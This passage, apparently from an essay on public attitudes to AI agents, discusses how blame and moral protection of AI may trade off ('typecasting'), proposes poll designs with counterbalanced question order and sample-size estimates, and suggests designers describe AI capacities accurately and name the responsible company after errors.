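Opinion trends alone won't show which view is right. As AI agents act more independently, they will probably become more fluent and familiar, and people will hear about more accidents. A scandal involving one agent may also lower people's regard for the rest. If concern for AI fell over the next five years, typecasting would be one of several possible reasons.

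People may also prevent the change by insisting on control. In the Collective Intelligence Project's round on agents, about eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. If the family approves every payment, they may continue to see themselves as the ones acting and the agent as a tool.

### What pollsters and designers can do

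Pollsters should ask about responsibility and protection separately. If a single question asked whether AIs should be "treated like people," a respondent who wanted to punish AIs like people but not protect them would have no good answer. Pollsters should also ask separately whether an AI can feel, because people may refuse to protect something they believe can feel, or may protect something they believe can't, such as a river.

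Varying the order of the questions would keep one answer from always influencing the other, and would also be a simple way to test typecasting. A pollster could describe an AI agent that deleted a company's files, then ask half the sample about blame before protection and the other half about protection before blame. If thinking about blame makes the agent seem like less of a patient, people asked about blame first should be less willing to protect it than people asked about protection first.

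Dehumanization predicts the same result, so the poll should also include a version in which the agent saved the files and respondents are asked about praise instead of blame. Of the two explanations, only typecasting predicts that thinking about praise will also make respondents less willing to protect the agent.

Such a poll would need about 6,300 people, almost six times as many as YouGov surveyed in spring 2026. Two orders and two deeds make four groups, and each group would need about 1,570 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points when about half of people support protection.

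Pollsters should also report how many respondents are unsure. Excluding them from the Sentience Institute's 2024 figures would raise the share who believe sentient AI exists from 17 to 27 percent. Pollsters can't assume that weighting will correct an unrepresentative sample either. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis found that demographic differences explained only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern between Prolific users and their main sample.

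Designers can avoid encouraging either mistake by being accurate about what an AI can do and who is responsible for it. Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities, and Comșa urges developers to acknowledge the uncertainty about AI consciousness. A chatbot asked whether it suffers could explain that scientists disagree about how to tell and that its training shaped its answer. After an agent deletes a file, saying which company is responsible and how to reach someone who can restore the file is more useful than an apology from the agent. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94 percent want a person to step in when it makes an error.

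Some designers may want to go further and make their products sound less like agents, for example by replacing "I decided" with "the program selected". This should increase moral concern for the AI on the broad reading of typecasting, but reduce it on the general-mind view. A company could test this by randomly assigning users one of the two wordings, then asking them how much blame the AI deserves for a mistake and how wrong it would be to mistreat it.
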